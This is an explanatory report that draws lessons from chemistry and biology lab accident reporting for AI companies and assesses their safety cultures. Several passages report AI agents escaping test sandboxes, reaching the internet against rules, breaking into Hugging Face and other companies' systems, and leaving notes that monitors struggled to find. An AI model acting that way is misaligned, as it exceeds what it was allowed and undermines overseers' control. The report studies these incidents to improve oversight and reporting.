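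Private companies in Canada reported an average of 11.5 exposures a year per 1,000 licences between 2016 and 2023, compared with about 107 for academic laboratories. Companies may be more careful, their licences may typically cover less risky work, or they may report fewer of their exposures. In 2024, each exposure at a company affected four people on average, more than in any other sector. This pattern would be expected if companies mainly reported accidents too big to hide, but the numbers are small, and Tran and colleagues suggest that more people may have been working nearby.

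### What could an AI company copy?

An AI company could copy much of the internal structure without waiting for a law. It could appoint a safety officer who doesn't report to anyone responsible for meeting a launch date, and require staff to notify that officer of a serious finding within 24 hours and complete a standard form within 30 days. A committee could also review every report. NIH's draft requires at least two committee members from outside the institution and bars members from voting on their own projects. Publishing the minutes, with dangerous details removed, would let outsiders see whether the committee ever rejects a project.

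The definition of a release may be the most useful part of the laboratory system for AI companies to copy. Laboratories report an escape from primary containment without having to show that anyone was harmed. An AI company could similarly require a report whenever a model reaches a network or account outside its sandbox. Under that rule, OpenAI's staff would have filed a report around May 26, when they saw agents accessing the internet against the rules, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Someone outside the team might then have asked what the agents' notes were for. Most reported incidents would turn out to be harmless, but none of the 273 laboratory releases led to an illness, which suggests that a regulator can tolerate many reports of harmless incidents.

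Licensing gives officials powers that a company cannot create for itself. Because Canada licenses its laboratories, its health agency knows how many there are and can calculate accident rates. The CDC could stop Texas A&M's research because the university needed federal permission to do it. No American law requires a company to hold a licence to train an AI model, so officials who receive an incident report cannot respond by revoking one.

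**Public funding** gives NIH power over universities, but the largest AI companies do not depend on research grants. The government does buy their products and could require reporting in its contracts, though this would bind only companies that wanted the business. Public funding also helps explain why outsiders can request NIH's accident reports, whereas California exempts AI incident reports from its public records law.

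**An identifiable exposure** is the hardest part for AI developers to reproduce. A needle goes through a glove at a definite moment, and the injured person can go to a doctor. A sandbox escape is fairly similar, since it usually leaves a log entry. Ruth's discovery that a model gives good advice about a dangerous virus is not an accident in this sense, and a reporting form designed for spills would not fit it well.

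Rules in biology are meant to address that kind of danger before the work starts. In July 2026, the White House introduced a policy restricting experiments that could make pathogens more dangerous. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) explains that the policy judges research by its possible consequences, whereas earlier rules relied on a limited list of pathogens. Similarly, before Ruth runs her first test, an AI company's committee could decide which results would stop the release.

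## How do chemistry laboratories learn from accidents and near misses?

American chemistry laboratories have no national accident reporting system like the ones for dangerous pathogens. Much of what outsiders know about their failures comes from investigations of serious injuries. Two university accidents, just over a year apart, are among the best documented.

### The fire at UCLA

Sheri Sangji was 23 and had worked for less than three months in Patrick Harran's chemistry laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). On December 29, 2008, she was drawing tert-butyllithium, a liquid that ignites in air, into a plastic syringe when the plunger came out. She was not wearing a lab coat, and her sweater caught fire. She died of her burns 18 days later.

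*Investigation Report* (Baudendistel, 2009) examined the fire for California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA. Harran believed that a senior researcher, Paul Hurley, had trained Sangji in the procedure, but he had never checked. Hurley did not recall discussing the chemical's hazards with her and did not follow the manufacturer's instructions himself. Hurley had also pulled the plunger out of a syringe a few times and spilled some of the contents, though probably never a liquid that ignites in air. Those spills were near misses of the same kind as the accident that killed Sangji. Her syringe held 60 millilitres and she was trying to draw about 53, so she had little room for error.

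Scientific American reported that two months before the fire, UCLA's safety inspectors found more than a dozen deficiencies in Harran's laboratory, including staff without lab coats, and that nobody corrected them in time. A former manager of chemical safety told Baudendistel that if professors did not enforce the use of protective clothing, "nobody did".

In November 2007, a UCLA graduate student set his shirt on fire with ethanol and spent a week in hospital. The university did not report the accident to the state, and a Cal/OSHA investigator came across it in UCLA's records almost two years later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Serious lab accident at UCLA in 2007 was not reported*. UCLA also did not report an explosion that burned another student a week before Sangji's fire. Neither student was wearing a lab coat. A UCLA official told the Daily Bruin (2010) that the 2007 and 2008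 fires should not be linked, because the university had issued coats to both researchers. Baudendistel found no evidence that Sangji had ever received one. Even if she had, two people being burned while not wearing their coats would suggest that issuing coats was not enough.

In December 2011, prosecutors charged Harran and the university's governing board, the Regents, with wilfully breaking safety rules. It was apparently the first American criminal case over an accident in an academic laboratory. UCLA and Harran said that Sangji was a trained chemist who had chosen not to wear protective gear.

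The Regents settled with the Los Angeles County District Attorney's Office in July 2012. Under the office's *Prosecution Enforcement Agreement*, they accepted responsibility for the laboratory's conditions and endowed a $500,000 scholarship in Sangji's name. For four years, the safety director of every campus had to certify twice a year, under penalty of perjury, that the campus was complying. Harran settled in 2014, agreeing to 800 hours of community service, summer teaching and a $10,000 payment to a burn centre. The Los Angeles Times (2018) reported that a judge dismissed his case in September 2018, nine months early and over the prosecutors' objections. Sangji's family considered the deal barely a punishment.

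### The explosion at Texas Tech

On January 7, 2010, a graduate student at Texas Tech University was stirring an explosive compound when it detonated. He lost three fingers and injured an eye. He had taken off his goggles a few minutes earlier, thinking he had finished.

The Chemical Safety Board's *Texas Tech University Laboratory Explosion* describes how a student and a junior colleague made about 10 grams of an explosive compound, roughly 100 times the limit set by the two professors in charge. The professors had told only some of the students about the 100-milligram limit, expecting them to tell the others. None of the students the Board interviewed knew of a strict limit, and they thought 200 to 300 milligrams was acceptable. The two students made the larger amount because they wanted a single batch for all their tests. No written rule required them to ask a professor first.

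About three years earlier, a student in the same research groups had used the wrong units and made 30 grams of another explosive. A professor found out at a group meeting and immediately divided it into safer quantities. The student who later lost his fingers saw this happen. Nobody reported the near miss outside the groups or turned it into a written rule. He still went on to make a large batch himself, so just telling students about the earlier scare probably would not have been enough.

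In another incident around the same time, a reaction began to bang loudly and a frightened student ran away. People concluded that students should stay to advise the emergency services, but they could also have asked why nobody had assessed the reaction's hazards beforehand.

Responsibility for safety at Texas Tech was unclear before the explosion. Inspectors often found violations in the chemistry department's 118 laboratories and told the professor and the head of department, who also ran a laboratory, but frequently nothing changed. The safety office could not close a laboratory and saw itself as a "consultant". It answered to the vice president for administration and finance, who had no direct authority over professors. Some professors thought that inspectors who reported violations were building a case against them. After the explosion, the university moved the safety office under the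 vice president for research, who controls internal research funds.

### An investigator that cannot fine anyone

The Chemical Safety Board is an independent federal agency that investigates serious chemical accidents. Its investigators interview witnesses, examine the evidence, and consider the roles of managers, regulators and funders as well as the last person's mistake. The Board publishes the causes, addresses recommendations to named organisations, and tracks what those organisations do. In June 2015, for example, it accepted that Texas Tech had extended its safety plan to explosions and similar hazards (Chemical Safety Board, 2015).

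The Board cannot fine anyone or make a company follow its advice. The law also bars people from using the Board's conclusions in lawsuits for damages. This should make witnesses more candid, since a student who admits exceeding a limit is not telling an agency that can punish the university. Ménard and Trant (2020) argue in *A review and critique of academic lab safety research* that scientists often see accident investigations as punishment, which makes them report less.

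The protection is incomplete because it covers the Board's conclusions but not the underlying facts, and because another agency can investigate the same accident. The two university cases also don't prove that separating investigation from punishment works. Harran gave evidence under oath to a criminal investigator, with his own lawyer and UCLA's in the room, which made relaxed reflection unlikely. But Hurley told the same investigator about his syringe spills.

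People can ignore an investigator who has no power over them. In November 2026, the Chemical Safety Board renewed a warning about equipment that lets chemical plants shut off leaks remotely. Its recommendations to two federal regulators on this equipment had been open for more than two years, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Chemical Safety Board Renews Warning on Industrial Fire Safeguards* (2026). Neal Langerman, a chemical safety consultant, wants universities to consider safety records when promoting professors, and funders to refuse grants to those with poor records. Ménard and Trant knew of no professor who had lost a job or funding because of a poor safety record.

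Langerman is right that professors need a reason to care, but a professor whose promotion depends on having few accidents also has a reason to hide them. A university could avoid this by punishing professors who conceal accidents or ignore inspectors, while counting honest reports in their favour. The UCLA prosecution also shows the value of a separate authority that can impose penalties. The Regents had to certify their campuses' compliance because they faced criminal charges.

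The Board's future is uncertain. The Trump White House has repeatedly tried to abolish it, citing "fiscal responsibility" and a changed role for the federal government, according to AIHA's *Budget Proposal Would Eliminate CSB, Begin Closure This Fiscal Year* (2025). The main chemical industry association has lobbied to keep it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Threatens Key OSHA Ally With Plan for Chemical Safety Cuts*. The Board cannot fine companies, which may make it easier for them to support it.

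Congress gave the Chemical Safety Board $14 million to last until September 30, 2026 (Safety+Health, *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding*). In May, the Board began investigating a tank rupture that killed 11 people at a paper mill in Longview, Washington. OPB (2026) pointed out that the money might run out before the investigation ended under the president's proposed budget. The Board was still operating in late November.

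### How many injuries go unreported?

About 2,400 scientists answered an international survey in 2012. According to Scientific American's *Safety Survey Reveals Lab Risks*, 86% believed their laboratories were safe, although just under half had been injured at work. The Scientist found in the same results that around 25% had injuries they did not report. The organisers initially published only an overview, not the raw data, so outsiders could not check how well the respondents represented scientists in general.

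Ménard and Trant cite studies in which 25% to 38% of laboratory workers had been in an accident or suffered an injury without telling their supervisor. These are percentages of workers, so a chemist who reported nine cuts but not a tenth would be included. *Evaluation of underreporting occupational accidents among workers who handle laboratory animals*, one of the few studies to count accidents, found that workers in Brazil had not reported 13 of 29 accidents (45%). That sample is very small, and handling animals carries different risks from chemistry. There is no reliable figure for near misses, which people probably report even less often because nobody needs treatment.

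The reasons for not reporting are less well measured. Ménard and Trant blame a habit of faulting the victim. They also describe a common belief that injuries are part of the job. They cite this belief as an obstacle to safety in general, but it could plausibly discourage reports too. Respondents to the 2012 survey, who were asked about safety in general, named "time and hassle" and apathy among the main barriers. In a survey of 1,034 university researchers described by UCLA (2019), those whose laboratories held frequent safety discussions were more likely to say that they would report an incident. Such discussions may encourage reporting, but people may not do what they say they would, and professors who hold these discussions may differ in other ways.

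### Are industrial laboratories safer?

Schröder and colleagues asked researchers in different sectors about their habits. Ménard and Trant give these figures from the survey:

| What researchers said they did | University | Government | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess the risks | 18% | 36% | 43% |
| Consistently wear a lab coat | 66% | 73% | 87% |
| Consistently wear eye protection | 61% | 76% | 83% |

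People tend to exaggerate their good habits, so the true figures may be lower in every sector. Schröder, quoted in *Survey results link role of principal investigators to lab safety* (2015), concluded that training from regulators is not enough and that professors must teach safety alongside research.

Before joining UCLA, Sangji worked for about four months as a junior chemist at a company called Norac Pharma. According to her supervisor, she watched each new procedure before doing it herself under supervision, and never worked without more experienced chemists present. Norac gave this account in response to a subpoena after her death, so it had some reason to emphasise its care. The contrast with UCLA is still striking, because she had done only one such transfer there before the fatal one, which was on a larger scale.

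The chemical industry also has formal safety methods that universities often lack. One is management of change, in which a worker who wants to depart from a safety procedure normally has to submit the change for review. At Texas Tech, such a review would have given someone a chance to stop the 10-gram batch. These methods do not make industry safe overall, as the 11 deaths at Longview show. A single failure can kill many more people in a factory than in a university laboratory because factories handle far larger quantities of chemicals.

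### From a near miss to a changed procedure

The Board recommended that Texas Tech create a system for reporting incidents and near misses, with one authority responsible for making sure that people fix the problems. Here is how such a system could have handled the 30-gram mistake:

1. The student stops work and calls the professor, who makes the explosive safe.
2. The student fills in a short form that day, stating what happened, how much material was involved and what could have gone wrong.
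3. A safety officer outside the research group judges how urgent the report is by the harm that could have resulted. Thirty grams of explosive is urgent even though nobody was hurt.
4. The officer and the group look for causes. They find that nobody checked the student's calculation and that the limit was not in writing.
5. The professor writes the limit into the procedure, has a second person check quantities and requires written approval for larger batches.
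6. The officer returns a month later to see whether people are following the new rules, and can stop the work if they are not.
7. The officer tells the student what changed and adds the case, without names, to a database that newcomers consult before starting similar work.

Stopping work matters because a near miss may be about to happen again. *A new approach for explosion accident prevention in chemical research laboratories* describes an explosion at another university. Researchers there had seen sparks from ungrounded equipment several times the day before, but nobody investigated the cause. The article recommends stopping all work after a high-risk near miss until someone has investigated it thoroughly.

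There is little direct evidence that near-miss systems reduce injuries in university laboratories. Ménard and Trant found that studies of safety programmes rarely included a comparison group or counted accidents. In one study, training improved students' knowledge and attitudes but not their behaviour. In another, students reported on one another's habits, and most bad habits, though not phone use, became less common. The second study is some evidence that reporting can change behaviour, but it does not show that reporting prevents injuries.

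The two university accidents may make near-miss reporting look more effective than it is. After an explosion, investigators search for earlier warnings and usually find some, but nobody counts the similar warnings that were not followed by an accident. Still, reporting takes only a short form and a few hours of an officer's time, so a laboratory does not need strong evidence to justify trying it.

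### What carries over to AI companies?

OpenAI's staff missed the significance of several warnings before their agents broke into Hugging Face, as the Texas Tech groups had before their explosion. After the explosion, the university stopped its work on explosives for about four months, and its partners stopped theirs for up to ten. OpenAI restarted its cyber tests within days of a near miss, and the break-in followed. After a near miss, an AI company could require someone outside the team to approve restarting the work, though it would not normally need to stop for months.

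AI companies could also share a database of near misses. Anthropic did not search its tests for escapes until OpenAI's announcement in July 2026. An anonymous entry about OpenAI's first warning in May might have prompted Anthropic to look two months earlier. The companies would have to leave out details that could help an attacker, but an entry such as "an agent reached the internet through a package store" reveals very little.

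The Chemical Safety Board would be harder to copy because Congress would have to create an equivalent. METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in at OpenAI's invitation and needed the company's permission to publish non-public information. A public board could choose its own cases and publish the causes, leaving fines to the states and other regulators. It would need more secure funding than the Chemical Safety Board has.

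Chemical accidents are much easier for outsiders to discover, because serious burns usually bring people to a hospital. UCLA told the state nothing about a student whose shirt caught fire in 2007, but he walked to an emergency room, so there were medical records of his burns. Physical evidence can still disappear. Harran acknowledged having drums removed from the laboratory after Sangji's fire, according to the Los Angeles Times' *UCLA lab fire probe criticized*, though campus police concluded that nobody had committed a crime.

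An AI agent's failed escape attempt may leave traces only in the developer's logs, whereas an attack on another organisation may also leave evidence with the victim. An AI company that wants to learn from near misses therefore has to keep those logs and let someone outside the team examine a sample of them, including logs from tests that nobody reported as unusual.

Chemists have a personal reason to take near misses seriously, because the next accident may injure them. Even so, about a quarter of the scientists in the 2012 survey had left injuries unreported. An engineer who ignores a sandbox escape mostly puts other people at risk, so an AI company has even less reason to expect staff to report problems without encouragement.

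The hazards also change faster in AI. Tert-butyllithium's tendency to ignite in air doesn't change, but a new AI model may behave quite differently from the last one. Lessons about a company's own procedures will therefore probably stay useful longer than lessons about a particular model. For example, a rule that staff must stop a test when an agent reaches the internet will still be useful after the company replaces that agent.

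## How can an outsider judge an AI company's safety culture?

Legislators, customers and job applicants usually can't inspect an AI company or question its staff the way Canadian health officials can at a virus laboratory. Outsiders like these have to judge the company's safety culture from what it publishes, what it does when safety costs it money, and what other people find out about it.

### Where the idea came from

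A group advising the International Atomic Energy Agency used the term "safety culture" in its 1986 report on that year's reactor explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine. In 1991, the group defined a good safety culture as one in which safety problems get the attention they deserve "as an overriding priority".

The group at first blamed mostly the operators, who had broken rules and switched off protective systems. In 1992 it revised its account and gave more weight to the reactor's design. In some conditions, inserting the control rods to shut the reactor down briefly increased its power. Engineers had seen this happen at another plant, Ignalina, in 1983, but the designers had not fixed it by 1986, and the operators at Chernobyl did not understand the danger.

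Researchers have since divided safety culture into parts, often following the psychologist James Reason's 1997 book *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents*. People have to report errors and near misses, which they will do only if the organisation treats honest mistakes fairly and saves punishment for recklessness. American pilots, for example, can report an error confidentially to NASA, and the aviation regulator will usually waive the penalty if they broke a rule by accident. The organisation also has to learn from reports by changing its procedures. Finally, leaders have to accept delay, because staff will soon notice if safety stops being the "overriding priority" when a launch date approaches.

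An organisation can be good at one part of safety culture and bad at another. OpenAI's staff noticed their agents' notes in May 2026 and a monitor raised an alarm in June, so people had the information but failed to learn from it.

### Do surveys and audits predict accidents?

Staff surveys predict ordinary injuries, but not very well. Jeremy Beus and colleagues pooled earlier studies in 2010 and found that past injuries predicted an organisation's survey results better than the results predicted later injuries. People probably rate safety lower after a colleague gets hurt. The questions that best predicted injuries asked whether managers were committed to safety.

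Rare disasters are harder to predict. In March 2010, consultants surveyed workers on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig for its owner, Transocean. The consultants rated the rig relatively strong in many areas, but workers said that they feared reprisals for reporting problems and that people entered false data in the safety tracking system. The rig exploded that April, killing 11 people. Anyone who read only the overall rating would have missed the problems the survey found.

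Audits can miss a serious problem too. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a football-sized hole into the reactor's steel lid, even though the regulator's published indicators for the plant had looked good.

No comparable research exists for AI companies, which have had too few serious accidents for anyone to test a survey against. An outsider should therefore look more closely after seeing a bad sign and be cautious about trusting a good one.

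### David Robinson's case for nuclear-style care

David Robinson judged OpenAI's culture as an employee. He had helped draft the Preparedness Framework, the company's main safety framework, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* (2026). In the essay he published when he resigned, he argued that better rules would not be enough unless people at AI companies also changed how they work.

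He argued that the failures from OpenAI's trial and error, which the company calls iterative deployment, grow as models become more capable. He wanted slow planning and several layers of protection instead, so that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as writing, "AI companies don't know how – but other people do." According to Bot Mutiny, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe.

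华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a Chinese account of the essay, describes a training run in which a monitor raised an alarm but nothing shut the model down automatically. Someone stopped the run by hand two and a half hours later. A nuclear reactor, by contrast, has instruments that shut it down within seconds. Robinson proposed borrowing the safety experience of industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and developing a way to ensure that models behave safely when nobody is watching before building much more capable ones.

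The first proposal is easy to defend because an AI company could install an automatic shutdown without knowing exactly what its next model will do. Giving up trial and error completely is harder to defend. Nuclear engineers can calculate how a reactor will behave as it heats up, but nobody can do that for a new model, and companies learn some of a model's faults only by letting people use it. Trial and error is reasonable as long as the company can recover from its errors, so Robinson's case is strongest for models that might cause irreversible harm.

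Robinson's second proposal could take years, and a company that adopted it alone would expect its competitors to overtake it. He seems to have understood this, because he wanted stronger incentives for safety from outside the company. He wrote that he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting" that they seldom had time to consider big changes. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down.

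### Concerns raised and resolved

The most direct evidence of a reporting culture would be the number of concerns staff raised, how many the company resolved, and how quickly. No large AI developer regularly publishes these figures.

A company could also make such figures look good without lying. It could count every closed case as resolved, even those Compliance closed because it decided the right people were already dealing with the matter. It could discourage reports and present the low total as evidence that staff had few worries. A more useful figure would be the number of concerns that led the company to change a test, a safeguard or a release date. An outside body could also anonymously survey the people who had raised concerns, asking whether they thought the company had resolved them.

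### Delayed releases

A delay is better evidence of a safety culture than a statement of values because it costs the company money. Constantin reported that OpenAI shelved the launch of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, around the start of October 2026 after it failed the company's safety tests. 630 KHOW's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) adds that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model did not meet the company's safety standards. In August, OpenAI had also paused some work on Astra because of its hacking abilities. These decisions are good evidence that someone at OpenAI can stop a launch, and they count against the simplest version of Robinson's complaint.

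A company could fake a safety delay by announcing an unrealistic date and then missing it, or by citing safety when the product was not ready for other reasons. To rule this out, an outsider needs to know which test the model failed, whether the company set the pass mark beforehand, and what it changed before releasing the model or its successor. OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra, so comparing its results with the delayed model's would be especially informative.

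A company's written promises to delay are also worth checking. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework commits the company to stop further development of a model that reaches certain critical capabilities. Not For Private Gain points out that this commitment is missing from the Frontier Governance Framework, a narrower document that OpenAI published in May 2026 to comply with SB 53 and the European code. OpenAI could therefore break its strictest promise without necessarily facing a penalty under SB 53. OpenAI had also promised to review the Preparedness Framework at least once a year, but by September the document was 17 months old. It did not specify safeguards for a model with critical capabilities, so OpenAI had to work them out after Astra appeared to need them.

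The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. However, Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model because of the model's hacking ability, and in June it publicly released a successor with more safeguards.

### Dissent in published reports

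If two of the five biologists who reviewed Ruth's result wanted to delay the release, the company could show readers that it tolerates disagreement by including their view in the system card. Anthropic came close to this in 2025, when it published a review by one of its own teams alongside its pilot risk report. It has also published unwelcome results. In a February 2026 report on a new model, it disclosed "elevated susceptibility to harmful misuse", including some support for chemical weapons work, according to Tech Brew (2026).

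A company could fake openness by publishing a mild objection and leaving out a serious one. The best safeguard would be to let dissenters say publicly whether the company described their views fairly.

Staff can also put their views on record themselves. On July 28, 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories at launch (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and 1,171 by the next day. They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and could then improve faster than people's ability to control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace" this work.

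Some news coverage made the letter sound more drastic than it was. ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) presented it as a call to slow AI development, but the signatories had asked for the means to slow down if necessary, which a company could accept much more easily.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) lists many leaders among its signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, OpenAI's chief scientist, Meta AI's chief scientist and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. A junior engineer risks little by signing the same letter as the boss, so the number of signatures is weak evidence that staff can safely criticise their own company. The personal comments are a little more revealing. Two came from OpenAI staff. Leo Gao described a "deadly race" in which no company would stop alone, and Micah Carroll worried that work on reducing risks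 might fall behind.

The executives who signed the letter admitted that competition puts each company under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. If so, even leaders who care about safety may find it hard to accept delay, so an outsider should not rely too much on their good intentions.

### The standing of the safety team

In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed catastrophic risks. An update to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson's denial: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team". The Financial Times did not withdraw its report, and The Next Web acknowledged that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing.

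The two sides agree on much of what happened. Dylan Scandinaro, who had led Preparedness for about five months, moved to a narrower job on AI that improves itself. OpenAI gave responsibility for biological and cyber risks to senior staff in existing teams. The company says that these leaders and the one for AI self-improvement all report to Jain. The disagreement over whether a "team" still exists is therefore partly about what the word means.

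Under the new arrangement, specialists work next to the engineers and may see problems earlier. A central safety team, by contrast, can become a place where people send warnings and then forget them. But specialists may find it harder to object to the plans of people they work with every day, and everyone may miss a danger that falls between two subjects. OpenAI made a similar argument for integration when its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left in July. Mark Chen, its head of research, told WIRED that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in launch decisions.

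Under the Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model has crossed a critical threshold, and OpenAI's leaders could already override its advice before the reorganisation. The Next Web's worry that nobody would now be clearly responsible for this decision therefore overstates the change. The reorganisation affects who gathers the evidence more than who makes the final decision. OpenAI had previously dissolved its Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams, so its staff have some reason to doubt that any safety team will last. Still, the company stopped GPT-6.1 Astra after the reorganisation.

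Job titles and team names are easy to fake. A company can call ordinary product testers a safety team, or give a safety chief an impressive title and no power. Outsiders should ask whether that person can stop a launch, who can overrule them, and how long people stay in the job. OpenAI could settle much of the Preparedness dispute by publishing organisation charts from before and after July that show how many people work on each danger.

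### Near misses

A company that voluntarily discloses a near miss tells outsiders that its staff noticed the event and that its leaders would accept some embarrassment. But it could publish harmless oddities and withhold serious cases, or publish just before a journalist does and take credit for openness. Outsiders can check who found the incident first.

By this test, Anthropic did better than OpenAI in the best-documented incidents of 2026. Anthropic announced its own, while outsiders were first to disclose OpenAI's two. The sample is very small, and Anthropic started looking only after OpenAI's announcement.

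Google also confirmed that its models had broken into real systems during tests, according to The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Figures on staff concerns** | None published | None published | None published | None published | None published |
| **Release delayed or limited for safety** | Restricted access to Mythos | Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra; board committee twice requested delays | None found | None found | None found |
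| **Dissent on the public record** | Internal review published in 2025; staff signed the July letter | Staff signed the July letter; three dismissed researchers dispute the company's account | Staff signed the July letter | Staff signed the July letter; the company enforced a non-disparagement agreement | None found in company reports; an engineer's lawsuit alleges retaliation |
| **Standing of safety staff** | A founder has served as the officer for the safety framework | Board committee can halt a release; Preparedness reorganisation disputed | Unclear who could halt a release against the executives' wishes | Senior AI managers receive reports under a planned procedure | No evidence of a meaningful safety team by June |
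| **Near misses and test incidents** | Several reports, including minor cases | Six reports in September; outsiders exposed the wiki incident | Confirmed break-ins during tests | Disclosed a break-in during testing | None found |

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is the best-known attempt to compare the companies. The July 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. Institute staff collected public documents and sent each company a survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. A panel of seven experts then gave each company a letter grade in each area, and the institute averaged the grades.

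The area called Governance and Accountability has four indicators. One is the company's structure and mandate. The others concern whistleblowing: whether the company publishes its policy, how good the policy is, and what its reporting culture and track record are like. The Future of Life Institute gave these grades:

| Company | Governance and Accountability | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B | C+ |
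| OpenAI | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | C- | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- |
| Z.ai | F | D- |
| xAI | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

Meta's entry shows why outsiders should assess a company's culture separately from its policies. The institute considered the quality of Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable, but said the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways.

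The index also has serious weaknesses. Its evidence ends on June 3, 2026, before the Hugging Face break-in, the reorganisation of Preparedness and OpenAI's October dismissals. Individual grades are confidential, so readers can't tell whether the panel agreed. An overall B might mean that all seven experts gave a B, or that three gave an A, one a B and three a C. Each expert could also decide how much weight to give each indicator, so readers can't tell how much of Anthropic's B comes from whistleblowing.

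The track record is also hard to grade because a company whose staff are too frightened to talk may have no reported cases. The Future of Life Institute seems aware of this, since it criticised Z.ai for having no clear whistleblowing channel even though it knew of no incidents there. In an earlier edition, the institute acknowledged that it scored companies on norms that are less prominent in Chinese corporate culture, so the low Chinese grades partly reflect different expectations about publishing.

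The institute also campaigns for limits on advanced AI, so it is not a neutral observer of the industry. Elsewhere in the index, it gives companies credit for endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence and for answering its own survey. This doesn't make the governance grades wrong, but they are more useful as a guide to the evidence than as a measurement. The gap between Anthropic and xAI is large enough to take seriously, but the gap between OpenAI and Google DeepMind is too small.

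### Does the most open company look worst?

A company that reports every near miss gives journalists more to write about than one that reports nothing. The psychologist Amy Edmondson found a similar pattern in the 1990s when she studied medication errors in eight hospital units. The units with better leadership had higher recorded error rates, apparently because their nurses were more willing to report mistakes. An observer who did not know the error rates also found those units more open.

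The objection is right about raw counts. Anthropic's publishing more incidents than xAI doesn't show that xAI is safer, although some companies do report more incidents because they have more. But the objection doesn't apply to the AI Safety Index, where Anthropic came first partly because of its transparency. It is also only a limited defence of OpenAI, since outsiders discovered the wiki incident.

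An outside evaluator with access to companies' logs could tell whether one company records more incidents because it has more or because it catches more of them. Suppose one company has recorded 40 sandbox escapes and another has recorded four. The evaluator searches a random sample of logs at each company and finds 20 escapes in each sample. The first company had already recorded 16 of its 20, so it catches about 80% of escapes, and its true total is about 50. The second had recorded two of its 20, or 10%, so its true total is about 40. The companies had similar numbers of escapes, but the first recorded a much larger share.

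METR used similar reasoning when it tested how many of the agents' messages it could find in OpenAI's transcripts. But an escape that is hard for the company to notice may also be hard for the evaluator to notice. The true totals would then be higher at both companies, possibly by different amounts.
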